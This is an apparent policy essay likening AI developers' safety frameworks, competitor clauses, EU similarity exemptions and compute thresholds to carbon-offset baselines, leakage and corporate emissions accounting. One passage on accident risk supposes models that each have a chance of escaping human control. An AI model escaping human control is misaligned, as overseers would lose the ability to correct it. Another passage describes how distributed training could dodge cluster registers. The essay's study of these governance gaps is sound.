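One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements. For biological and chemical weapons, the framework compares a model's help to novices with "tools available in 2021". METR notes that Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Rivals' releases cannot raise either baseline. But a fixed comparison gradually stops distinguishing between new models, because nearly all of them will be far more useful than the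 tools of 2021.

### When rivals set the baseline

Even if a company uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model counts as dangerous, it may let its rivals' conduct influence how strongly it protects that model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), examined the safety frameworks that thirteen AI organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

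| Company | Comparison with other models or tools | Version quoted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | "We might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent measures | May 2025, since revised |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security for a model without "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models" that have weaker security | September 2025 |
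| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model" | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Considers uplift beyond available tools, including "currently available open-weights models" | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Looks for uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | February 2025 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic say outright that they may respond to a rival by lowering their safeguards. Microsoft's and Amazon's wording is vaguer and might have little effect. Taken literally, Meta's test is the most permissive. If two models could each enable the same attack, the attack would still occur if either one were absent, so neither would be critical and each developer could truthfully deny making any difference. The Chinese gas-fired power stations had the opposite problem, since they could hardly all have depended on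 offset credits.

OpenAI's competitor clause has the most conditions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting this framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, shows the company still applying the framework to its Astra model. The separate governance framework from May, with the 2021 baseline, has no competitor clause.

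There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If anybody can download an equally capable model without safeguards, strict filters on a second model may stop very few attackers, but they still cost money, take time and put the more careful company at a disadvantage. On this view, a developer whose model adds nothing to existing danger should not bear extra duties because of that model. The argument resembles the principle of additionality, which is sound even though offset developers abused it, and Williams and colleagues accept that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible.

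Their objection is that a company can seldom know enough about a rival to apply the principle, because it would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own and less protected. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not yet say whether its own model had crossed a danger threshold, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution. Judging a rival's model is harder still, because rivals may exaggerate what their models can do and have good reasons to keep some safeguards secret. Exaggeration and secrecy both make the rival look more dangerous than it is, which raises the baseline.

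Even with perfect information, a second poorly protected model can add risk. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which the total risk from deliberate misuse would stay the same: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no advantage from using the two models together. The last condition seems unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths. The added risk is clearer for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, more people are harmed when a second company allows its chatbot to do the same. And if each of two models independently had a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be almost 2%.

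The least careful company could end up setting the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen suddenly, when one company defects and the others follow, or slowly, as each company accepts a small increase in risk and the increases add up. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a broader review, also warns of a collective weakening of standards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit the decline, but it would still allow a company to be only slightly more protective than the worst performer. European transport rules also use a relative standard, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which compares it with good practice instead of the weakest competitor.

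### Models similar to ones already assessed

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, sets out a more careful comparison. Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model only if all three conditions hold. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the risk in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. The developer must also know of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially.

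A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluation before release, and its developer need not give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also exempts the developer from publishing a summary of its safety report. OpenAI uses the same provision to skip updates to its model reports, which it otherwise reviews every six months.

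The provision saves evaluators a lot of repeated testing that would reveal little. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three Claude models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for them.

Two features make this baseline harder to inflate than a competitor clause. First, the developer must have enough information about the reference model. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models and for models whose details the developer can fully inspect, so a rival's closed model would rarely qualify. Second, the reference model must have passed the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. A model that skipped part of the assessment because it was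 similar to a reference model should therefore not be able to serve as the reference for the next one, so small increases cannot build up along a chain. If a reference model stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped work.

The exception for older models is weaker, because some of them never went through the Code's process. But a new frontier model will rarely score as low as a model from before July 2025, so the exception mostly helps smaller models. A greater weakness is that the developer itself judges similarity and benefits from a low benchmark score, though the Code does require serious efforts to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

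The Code exempts a model from its commitment to security against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. However, a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, so the exemption depends on which capabilities the developer compares. The baseline also rises whenever another company releases a stronger downloadable model, which widens the exemption whether or not that model was safe to release.

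### Who chooses the assessors

A disputed baseline needs an independent check. Accredited auditors reviewed carbon credits from the start, but project developers chose and paid the auditors, many of whom approved implausible figures. AI rules differ only partly from this arrangement.

Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, the developer appoints the outside evaluators. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. As written, that standard is demanding, but it leaves open whether an ordinary fee counts as dependence. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without outside evaluators if it takes the extra uncertainty into account. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as an adequate search.

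California recently enacted two laws on AI auditing. According to the Governor, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. It is unclear from the Governor's summary who will select and pay the auditors. A registry can exclude unqualified firms, but the carbon schemes had accreditation too, so much will depend on whether auditors that approve bad work risk being removed. The Governor's November 2026 proposals would go further by setting state standards and requiring independent testing throughout development.

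The federal arrangement is closer to the carbon model because the companies choose their own auditors and would normally pay them. Under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six large companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters.

Developers have also begun to admit assessors voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilot's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These are useful protections, and few carbon auditors had comparable access to their clients' work. But OpenAI selected the assessors, and its governance framework states only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts.

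### How far the likeness holds

Safety claims measured against a baseline only partly resemble offset credits, and the resemblance is strongest for competitor clauses. A developer that relies on such a clause benefits from a high baseline, makes the comparison itself and has poor information about the competitor. It may also have helped raise the baseline, since any weakly protected model it releases becomes part of what is "already available" when the next model arrives. Similarly, some HFC-23 plants produced extra waste gas so that they would be paid to destroy it.

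AI evaluators have an advantage over forest auditors, who cannot observe the same forest both cleared and protected. For some tasks, evaluators can observe both sides of the comparison by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model. But these experiments measure only how much the model helps with the task. They cannot show whether an attacker would have found a rival's model, or how often help leads to a catastrophe.

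Researchers have measured over-crediting in hundreds of carbon projects, whereas Williams and colleagues document what AI companies' clauses permit and give no case of a company using one to lower its safeguards. The carbon record is therefore a reason to repair these clauses before companies come to depend on them. A baseline set at a specific date would keep gradual increases visible. A company citing a rival's weaker safeguards could also be required to convince an assessor chosen by someone else.

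## Leakage: activity that moves outside the rules

Even with an honest baseline, a rule can fail because the activity it controls moves out of reach. Forest schemes deduct a percentage for this. For a national climate policy, economists calculate a leakage rate:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the regulated area ÷ cut in emissions inside it

Suppose a country puts a price on carbon, and its steelworks cut their emissions by 10 million tonnes. Cleaner production accounts for 7 million. The other 3 million disappear because the steelworks lose orders to foreign competitors, whose older furnaces emit 4 million tonnes to make the same steel. The leakage rate is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, and global emissions fall by 6 million tonnes. If the whole cut had come from lost orders, the rate would have been 133%, and the policy would have raised global emissions.

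Politicians worry most about leakage through lost orders. Production can move quickly, when a foreign plant with spare capacity takes the work, or over many years, as firms build their next plant elsewhere. Leakage can also happen without any factory moving. When regulated countries burn less coal, oil and gas, world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more. Some leakage happens only on paper. A power company with clean and dirty plants can assign the clean output to the regulated buyer and the dirty output to everyone else, so the buyer's reported emissions fall while every plant runs as before.

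The leakage rate can also be negative. If a carbon price leads firms to develop cleaner technology that they also use in their foreign plants, emissions outside the regulated area fall too.

### Forecasts and measurements

Economists usually forecast leakage with models of the world economy. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) collected 217 forecasts from 25 studies of schemes in which governments cap emissions and firms trade allowances. The forecasts ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. They were almost five percentage points lower for each additional 10% of global emissions that a scheme covered. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) reports an even wider range of forecasts for the Kyoto Protocol, from 5% to 130%.

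Kyoto was a good test case because it bound most industrial countries but not China or India. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) estimated the carbon dioxide emitted in making traded goods. Countries with Kyoto commitments imported about 8% more of this embodied carbon from countries without commitments than they otherwise would have, and the imports were about 3% more carbon-intensive.

A companion study, *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012), found that the commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce carbon footprints, which count the emissions caused by what a country's residents consume and invest in, wherever the goods were made. Taken at face value, these results mean that emissions from imports cancelled out the domestic cuts.

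That conclusion is less secure than the 8% figure. Countries that ratified Kyoto may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the study used membership in the International Criminal Court to predict ratification. This works only if joining the court has no connection with emissions except through ratification. In addition, most countries ratified in 2002, China's first year in the World Trade Organization, when manufacturing was already moving there for other reasons.

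Studies of individual firms in the EU's emissions trading system have mostly found less leakage. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used emissions that 1,122 multinationals reported by region between 2007 and 2014. These firms already had plants abroad, so they could have shifted production more easily than most. If they had, the European share of their emissions should have fallen faster in firms that the trading system covered than in the others. The study found no significant difference, and its data ruled out a leakage rate above about 14%. But the data did not show orders lost to rival companies, which would also count as leakage.

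Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, found a different result in Africa. They located almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of multinationals and used emissions maps to estimate emissions around each one. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014, emissions around French-owned subsidiaries grew about 2.4% more than around German-owned ones. More generally, emissions rose around the subsidiaries of firms that faced higher carbon prices in Europe.

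The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A 2% rise at African sites may be tiny next to a multinational's European emissions, so it could be real and still not show up in a global total. The maps may also pick up neighbouring factories. Neither study found a statistically significant change in the firms' worldwide emissions, the measure that matters most. Dechezleprêtre's team emphasises that its estimate of the worldwide cut was close to its estimate of the European one, while Känzig's team reads the lack of a clear change as a sign that firms moved their emissions.

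The evidence of movement is most consistent for investment. When Chen and colleagues pooled the better-measured studies, they found no significant effect on trade in goods or on transfers within firms, but a significant one on where firms invested. German companies with little heavy equipment were more likely than others to expand abroad. Even a low carbon price can apparently be enough, since Chinese firms moved investment and emissions out of regional pilot schemes where carbon cost only about $5 a tonne.

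### What free allowances hide

The finding of little leakage in Europe comes from a period when the EU gave industries at risk of leakage most of their allowances free. A cement maker that emitted one tonne less could sell one more allowance, so it still had a reason to cut emissions. But a company generally keeps receiving free allowances only while its plant operates, so it would lose a valuable subsidy if it closed the plant and moved abroad.

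Low leakage could therefore mean that the carbon price would never have driven much production away, or that the EU in effect paid firms to stay. *The Economics of Carbon Leakage Mitigation Policies* (Ambec, Esposito and Pacelli, 2024) shows in a trade model that free allowances can even reverse leakage by attracting carbon-intensive producers. Prices were also modest, falling from €24 a tonne in 2008 to €4 in 2013. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues accept that both explanations are possible, and conclude only that modest differences in carbon prices do not seem to cause leakage. Their result is little evidence of what would happen under a high price without free allowances, which the EU is now introducing.

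### California's electricity imports

California imports about a third of its electricity. The state cannot regulate a coal plant in Arizona, so when its carbon market began in 2013, the state made power importers responsible for the emissions from the electricity they brought in. This rule closed one route for leakage but opened another.

Suppose a Californian utility buys from a coal plant in Arizona, and an Arizonan utility buys from a hydroelectric dam in Oregon. If they swap contracts, California's recorded emissions fall by everything the coal plant emits, even though both plants generate exactly as much as before. This is called resource shuffling. Importers can also report power they cannot trace to a particular plant at a default emission factor of about 0.43 tonnes per megawatt-hour, typical of gas. Coal power emits about one tonne, so an importer of untraced coal power pays for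 less than half of its emissions.

In *Leakage from Sub-national Climate Initiatives*, the economists Caron, Rausch and Winchester forecast a leakage rate of 46% if California did nothing to prevent it. The state banned resource shuffling, but the ban covers plans made to reduce a carbon bill, and a utility can usually give another reason for dropping a coal contract. The regulator also exempted a list of common transactions. In *Leakage in California's Carbon Market*, Cullenward (2014) found that early trading was consistent with the leakage expected after these changes.

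The effect is hard to measure, as the most careful later estimate shows. In *California’s cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022) simulated the western power grid and also compared the actual output of its plants with that of similar plants elsewhere in the country.

| Year | Leakage rate in the simulation | Range consistent with actual output |
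|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 96% | 41% to 218% |
| 2016 | 83% | 17% to 177% |

The ranges are too wide to show whether the imports policy achieved half of the claimed emissions cuts or none. They exclude zero leakage, but only under the researchers' assumptions about how the two groups of plants would have developed without the policy. Lo Prete and colleagues describe the evidence as consistent with "some resource shuffling".

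The California Air Resources Board, which runs the state's carbon market, maintains that no leakage has occurred. It notes that emissions have fallen while gas and zero-emission generation have grown, and that two thirds of the coal capacity once contracted to California has closed. A closed plant cannot sell its power to other buyers. But cheap gas was closing coal plants across the United States in the same years, so the board would need to show that these plants would have stayed open without the carbon market.

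A policy with high leakage can still reduce total emissions. Fell and Maniloff estimated a leakage rate of roughly 50% for the carbon market that covers power stations in the north-eastern US states. Total emissions fell because generation moved largely from coal plants inside the market to cleaner gas plants outside it.

### Counting what people buy

Because national inventories are territorial, a steelworks that moves abroad leaves its home country's inventory, even if its old customers keep buying the steel. Consumption-based accounting corrects for trade:

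footprint = domestic emissions + emissions embodied in imports − emissions embodied in exports

A country's consumption emissions can differ greatly from its domestic emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, calculated that the carbon embodied in Switzerland's net imports in 2007 equalled almost 156% of its domestic emissions. The carbon embodied in China's net exports equalled about 30% of its domestic emissions. Consumption accounts make relocated production visible, but they require data on foreign factories and supply chains, which the importing country cannot easily check.

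The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism applies the idea to a few goods, mainly cement, steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Until the end of 2025, importers only had to report. Since 1 January 2026, they have owed a charge on the emissions from making the goods. The charge is tied to the price of EU allowances, minus any carbon price already paid abroad, and importers will pay it by buying certificates, starting in February 2027. Meanwhile, the EU is withdrawing free allowances from these industries, slowly at first and completely by 2034.

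The charge protects European producers only in their home market. As Ambec and colleagues point out, it doesn't help a European steelmaker compete for customers in Brazil unless the EU also gives exporters a rebate. It also doesn't stop leakage through fuel prices. In the forecasts that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges lowered leakage by about eight percentage points but fell well short of eliminating it.

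Europe's carbon border charge may also invite the shuffling seen in California, with companies sending their cleanest goods to the regulated market and the rest elsewhere. For example, a foreign company might make 1 million tonnes of steel a year in electric furnaces, at 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and 4 million tonnes in blast furnaces, at 2.2 tonnes. If it used to send Europe 1 million tonnes of its ordinary mix, making that steel emitted about 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it now sends only steel from the electric furnaces, the charge falls by more than 80%, but the company's total emissions stay the same.

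This works only while Europe buys no more than the company's clean plants can supply. If Europe buys more, the company has to build cleaner capacity or pay the charge. A regulator could also charge all imports at one rate, whichever plant they come from. Lo Prete and colleagues report that earlier simulations favoured this method for Californian electricity, with the rate based on the plants outside the state that would meet extra demand. The drawback is that imports from an unusually clean plant are then charged at the same rate as all others. The border charge has cost importers money for less than a year, so reshuffling under it is still a prediction.

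### Where AI laws apply

Whether a compute threshold can leak in the same way depends on what brings a model under the law.

| Rule | What brings a model or chip under it | What changes if training moves abroad |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A provider places the model on the EU market | Nothing in the provider's duties |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | A developer trains a model above the threshold | Little, as long as the state can still reach the developer |
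| US chip export controls | A company ships advanced chips to a restricted country or customer | A great deal, since the chips can sit in a third country and be rented out |

The EU's law is the closest to consumption accounting. It applies to anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever they are based, and counts all training operations towards the 10^25 threshold, wherever the chips are. A developer gains nothing by moving a training run from Ireland to Texas, just as a steelmaker subject to the border charge gains nothing by moving its furnace out of the EU.

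California's and New York's frontier AI laws place duties only on model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. An earlier California bill, which the Governor vetoed, would also have covered companies that supply computing power. California's definition of a developer does not mention where the data centre is, so a company with offices and customers in the state should remain covered if it trains its models elsewhere. A foreign developer with no presence in California would be much harder to reach.

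A market-based rule still has a gap, because harm from AI can cross borders. A developer could sell a small model in Europe and a more dangerous one everywhere else, which closely resembles resource shuffling. The European market would look safe, but someone outside Europe could still use the dangerous model to attack a European hospital.

There are commercial reasons to expect less leakage in AI than in electricity. Power from a coal plant and power from a dam are interchangeable to the customer, but a weaker model is a worse product, and Europe is a large market in which to sell a worse product. A developer that evaluates and protects a model for Europe will often sell it elsewhere with the same protections, much as OpenAI uses one governance framework for both California and the EU. This would be negative leakage, because safety work would spread beyond the places where the rule requires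 it.

### Training abroad and models kept out of Europe

The clearest evidence of AI activity moving to avoid a rule comes from chip export controls. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips. That November, the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres. Chip makers have also responded by designing products that fall just under the limits.

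Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains why this is possible. The controls work only if somebody checks who ultimately uses the chips, detects shipments diverted through third countries, and prevents restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls themselves do none of these things. Regulators could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, but a customer that one company refuses can divide its work among several others.

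Training has moved, but nobody has published a reliable measure of how much. There is no leakage rate either, because that would require a common unit for what the controls are meant to prevent. The companies were also trying to obtain chips, not to escape a safety law. Still, the episode suggests that if a compute threshold applied only to training on a country's own soil, developers could avoid it by training abroad. A steelworks takes years to move, but a developer that rents its chips can move its next training run by signing a different contract and copying its data, although it may worry about theft or struggle to find enough capacity. In the carbon studies, the firms with the least heavy equipment were the quickest to invest abroad, and a developer that rents is more mobile than any of them.

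The EU's rule can still cover a model trained overseas, but the compute used is harder to verify. Ansari notes that existing compute thresholds depend on figures that developers report themselves. Cloud companies' records could confirm those figures, but a European regulator has limited power over a company in Malaysia. Regulators face much the same difficulty when they apply the border charge to steel from foreign plants.

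Companies have also delayed or withheld AI products in the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, about four months after launching it in the United States and Britain, following questions from the Irish data protection authority. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Apple delayed its AI features for iPhones in the EU that year and blamed the bloc's competition rules for digital platforms.

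These cases show that European law can affect where a model is sold, but they are weak evidence about compute thresholds. They predate August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, and the companies mostly cited privacy, competition or general uncertainty. The exporting country can also restrict availability. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anyone counting the models unavailable in Europe would have to separate out such causes before blaming the AI Act.

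### Training spread over many small clusters

Training could also escape notice without leaving the country. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a wealthy developer that splits a training run among many small groups of chips in different places, each too small to appear on a register of large computing clusters. Rahman tests the idea against a proposed international agreement far stricter than any current law. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours strict limits on AI development.

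In the model, such a run could exceed existing legal thresholds, but it would waste much of its computing power and cost considerably more than training in one data centre. Rahman considers the extra cost unattractive today. The estimates extrapolate far from small experiments, and the largest published run of this kind used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold. Secret distributed training on a dangerous scale is therefore a worry about the future, though a reasonable one, because the techniques are improving and stricter rules would give developers more reason to pay for them.

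Distributed training is a narrower threat to the four current laws than it sounds, because dividing the work among a hundred sites does not reduce the total compute counted under the laws, and none of them relies on a register of clusters. To evade these laws, a developer would have to lie about its compute, which it could also do when using a single large data centre. Distributed training would matter more if governments began to search for undeclared runs, because they could detect a large data centre from its power supply or by satellite, but not scattered small ones.

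A register of clusters would need a minimum size, and computing could move to clusters below it. Chen and colleagues cite modelling of a similar effect in carbon markets, where exemptions for small emitters shift production towards unregulated firms that pollute more. Rahman recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed, and tracking individual chips with location checks. Most chips now in use don't support these checks, so they would take years to become effective.

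Other countermeasures need no new hardware. Rahman recommends rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, and investigations of large unexplained purchases. Rahman rejects limits on internet speed as too burdensome and monitoring of internet traffic as too easy to evade. A scattered operation needs more sites and staff than a single data centre, so more people could report it. Whistleblowing would work less well if a government were running the operation.

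## Boundary choices in corporate carbon inventories

A national inventory counts a steelworks' emissions until the plant closes or moves, but a company can remove emissions from its own inventory without changing its operations. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol lets it choose which sites to treat as its own and how to count the electricity it buys. These choices are lawful, and companies disclose most of them, but they can change a reported total severalfold. AI developers similarly choose which operations to include in training compute.

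### Scopes and control

The Protocol sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits directly, such as from boilers, vehicles and leaking refrigerants. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain, from the manufacture of its servers to its customers' use of its products. Scope 3 made up 86% of the 21.1 million tonnes of emissions reported in Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026).

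Before sorting emissions into scopes, a company has to decide which sites to include in its inventory. Under the ownership-share method, it counts each site's emissions in proportion to its stake. Under the operational-control method, it counts all emissions from the sites it runs and none from other sites, regardless of who owns them. Suppose a chemicals company called Norvik has stakes in three sites.

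| Site | Emissions (tonnes a year) | Norvik's stake | Who runs it | By ownership share | By operational control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical works | 300,000 | 100% | Norvik | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Power station | 2,000,000 | 45% | A partner | 900,000 | 0 |
| Storage terminal | 100,000 | 30% | Norvik | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 2,400,000 | | | 1,230,000 | 400,000 |

Norvik's scope 1 total is three times as high under ownership share as under operational control. If it chooses operational control, its share of the power station's emissions should appear in scope 3 as an investment, but only if Norvik reports scope 3 in full. If its partner also uses operational control, the partner reports all 2 million tonnes in scope 1. If the partner uses ownership share instead, it reports 1.1 million tonnes, and the other 900,000 are in neither company's scope 1.

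Even companies that use the same method can apply it differently. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all use operational control, but control can be split in a leased data centre, where the tenant may run the servers while the landlord runs the cooling. Meta moved the electricity for overhead such as cooling from scope 3 to scope 2 in its 2023 inventory, according to Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025). Alphabet put overhead electricity at such sites in scope 3 for 2025, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Alphabet's figures.

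### Two figures for the same electricity

Companies can calculate their scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emission factor of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emission factor of the electricity the company has contracted to buy.

Companies usually support market-based claims with renewable energy certificates. A generator receives one for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it feeds into the grid, and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. For each certificate, the buyer may count one megawatt-hour of its own electricity use as zero-emission.

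A hypothetical grid supplies 1 million megawatt-hours a year. An old wind farm generates 200,000 of them, and gas plants generate the rest, emitting 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour. The grid therefore emits 400,000 tonnes a year, an average of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A company that uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year buys 100,000 certificates from the wind farm.

| Tonnes a year | Before the purchase | After, if others adjust their average | After, if others do not |
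|---|---|---|---|
| Company, location-based | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Company, market-based | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All other customers | 360,000 | 400,000 | 360,000 |
| Actual emissions | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

The company's market-based figure falls to zero, but the wind farm and the gas plants run as before. The accounts still add up if the other customers remove the sold wind power from their average, raising that average to 0.44 tonnes. Otherwise, the market-based accounts omit 40,000 tonnes. Ernst & Young note that comprehensive emission factors for the remaining electricity exist only for Europe, so elsewhere two customers may claim the same wind power.

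Traders call a certificate unbundled if the buyer gets it without the electricity. David Patterson, a Google engineer writing for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, explains that unbundled certificates are cheap because a buyer can use one from anywhere on the same continent and any time in the same year. Companies on coal-heavy European grids can buy certificates from Norwegian dams that have been running for decades.

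### What certificates did to climate targets

Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues measured the effect in a 2022 study of 115 companies with targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks corporate plans against the goals of the Paris Agreement. The data came from CDP, a charity that collects company data on emissions and certificate purchases.

Between 2015 and 2019, the companies together reported a 31% cut in emissions from purchased energy. Excluding certificates that probably added no renewable power, the cut was about 10%. Most of that came from cleaner grids, and the companies offset part of it by using more electricity. The SBTi's minimum pace for limiting warming to 1.5°C was 4.2 percentage points a year, or about 17% over the four years, so the companies met it only by counting those certificates. Had companies kept relying on them, 42% of the scope 2 cuts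 they had pledged would not have been real, according to Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*.

The 10% figure depends on the researchers' judgement about which certificates work. They accepted those from long-term power contracts and discounted the rest, citing earlier evidence that certificate prices were too low and uncertain to influence investment. They may have discounted some certificates that helped a little and accepted some contracts that did not help at all.

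In a follow-up, *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) applied three stricter certificate rules to 206 companies, covering how close the generator was, how old it was and whether the buyer had a long-term contract. The companies had reported a 21% cut in emissions by 2022, which shrank only to 17% under these rules, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%. The total cut changed less than in the earlier study, perhaps partly because the stricter rules also disqualify certificates from the starting year, which raises the baseline for measuring progress. The few companies that had replaced weak certificates with stronger ones would look better under the new rules.

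### The technology companies' data centres

Data centres use so much electricity that the choice of method matters more to their owners than to most firms. The table compares scope 2 figures for four of the largest owners. Meta's figures are for 2024, although its most recent report covers 2025.

| Company | Period | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
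| Amazon | 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 | 83% |
| Alphabet | 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 81% |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 77% |
| Meta | 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 | Over 99.9% |

These figures cover whole companies, including Amazon's warehouses. Meta also reports emissions for its data centres alone, which were 5.86 million tonnes by location and 135 tonnes by market. Its site in Altoona, Iowa, used almost 1.6 million megawatt-hours in 2024, for which Meta reported 666,000 tonnes by location and zero by market. Between 2020 and 2024, Meta's location-based scope 2 emissions more than doubled, while its market-based figure fell by about 85%. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that the footprint of Meta's electricity use grew by almost 38% in 2025, and that its emissions across all scopes that year were 21.7 million tonnes by location but 11.9 million after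 contracts and other adjustments.

The choice also affects how important electricity seems. Trellis reports that electricity accounts for 5% of Amazon's footprint, using the market-based figure. *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* (Cruz, 2026) gives Amazon's total footprint as 80.9 million tonnes. Replacing the market-based electricity figure in that total with the location-based one would raise electricity's share to about 22%. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Amazon lists the market-based figure in the main table and the location-based one in a footnote.

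Certificates can greatly reduce a company's reported emissions. In February 2025 Microsoft stopped using unbundled certificates bought under short-term agreements. Its market-based emissions rose more than tenfold in that financial year, from 0.26 to 2.71 million tonnes, while its location-based emissions rose by 21%. Most of the increase in the market-based figure therefore came from the accounting change. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) calls the certificates "non-additional" and says the company would rather spend the money on new power for the grid. Accepting a worse figure, as Microsoft did, is unusual in the history of carbon accounting.

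Microsoft nevertheless reported that 100% of its electricity was renewable that year. That percentage includes the renewable share of ordinary grid power. Microsoft matched 34.5 million of the 37 million megawatt-hours it used, or 93%, through contracts, certificates and its own generation. Google also reports 100% over a year, but Cruz notes that in 2025 it matched only about 65% of its consumption with carbon-free electricity from the same grid in the same hour.

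Some companies have added their own boundaries. In 2025 Google introduced an "ambition-based" total that, according to Cruz, leaves out about 4.4 million of the 18.8 million tonnes in its Protocol-aligned inventory. Microsoft and Meta also publish totals based on criteria set by their managers, alongside the standard figures.

Outside review does little to settle which figure is best, because reviewers, like offset auditors, mainly check whether a company applied its method correctly. Ernst & Young warns in both reviews that different acceptable techniques "can result in materially different measurements".

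### Selling the plant

Norvik could also lower its total by selling its stake in the power station. Under ownership share, its scope 1 emissions would fall by 73%, from 1,230,000 to 330,000 tonnes. If Norvik then bought electricity from the station, some of those emissions would count in its scope 2 total, where certificates could reduce them to zero.

In 2016 the Swedish state utility Vattenfall sold its German lignite mines and power stations to the Czech group EPH. The sale removed some of Europe's dirtiest plants from Vattenfall's inventory, but most of them kept running. A sale can even raise emissions if the buyer runs a plant harder or keeps it open longer than the seller would have.

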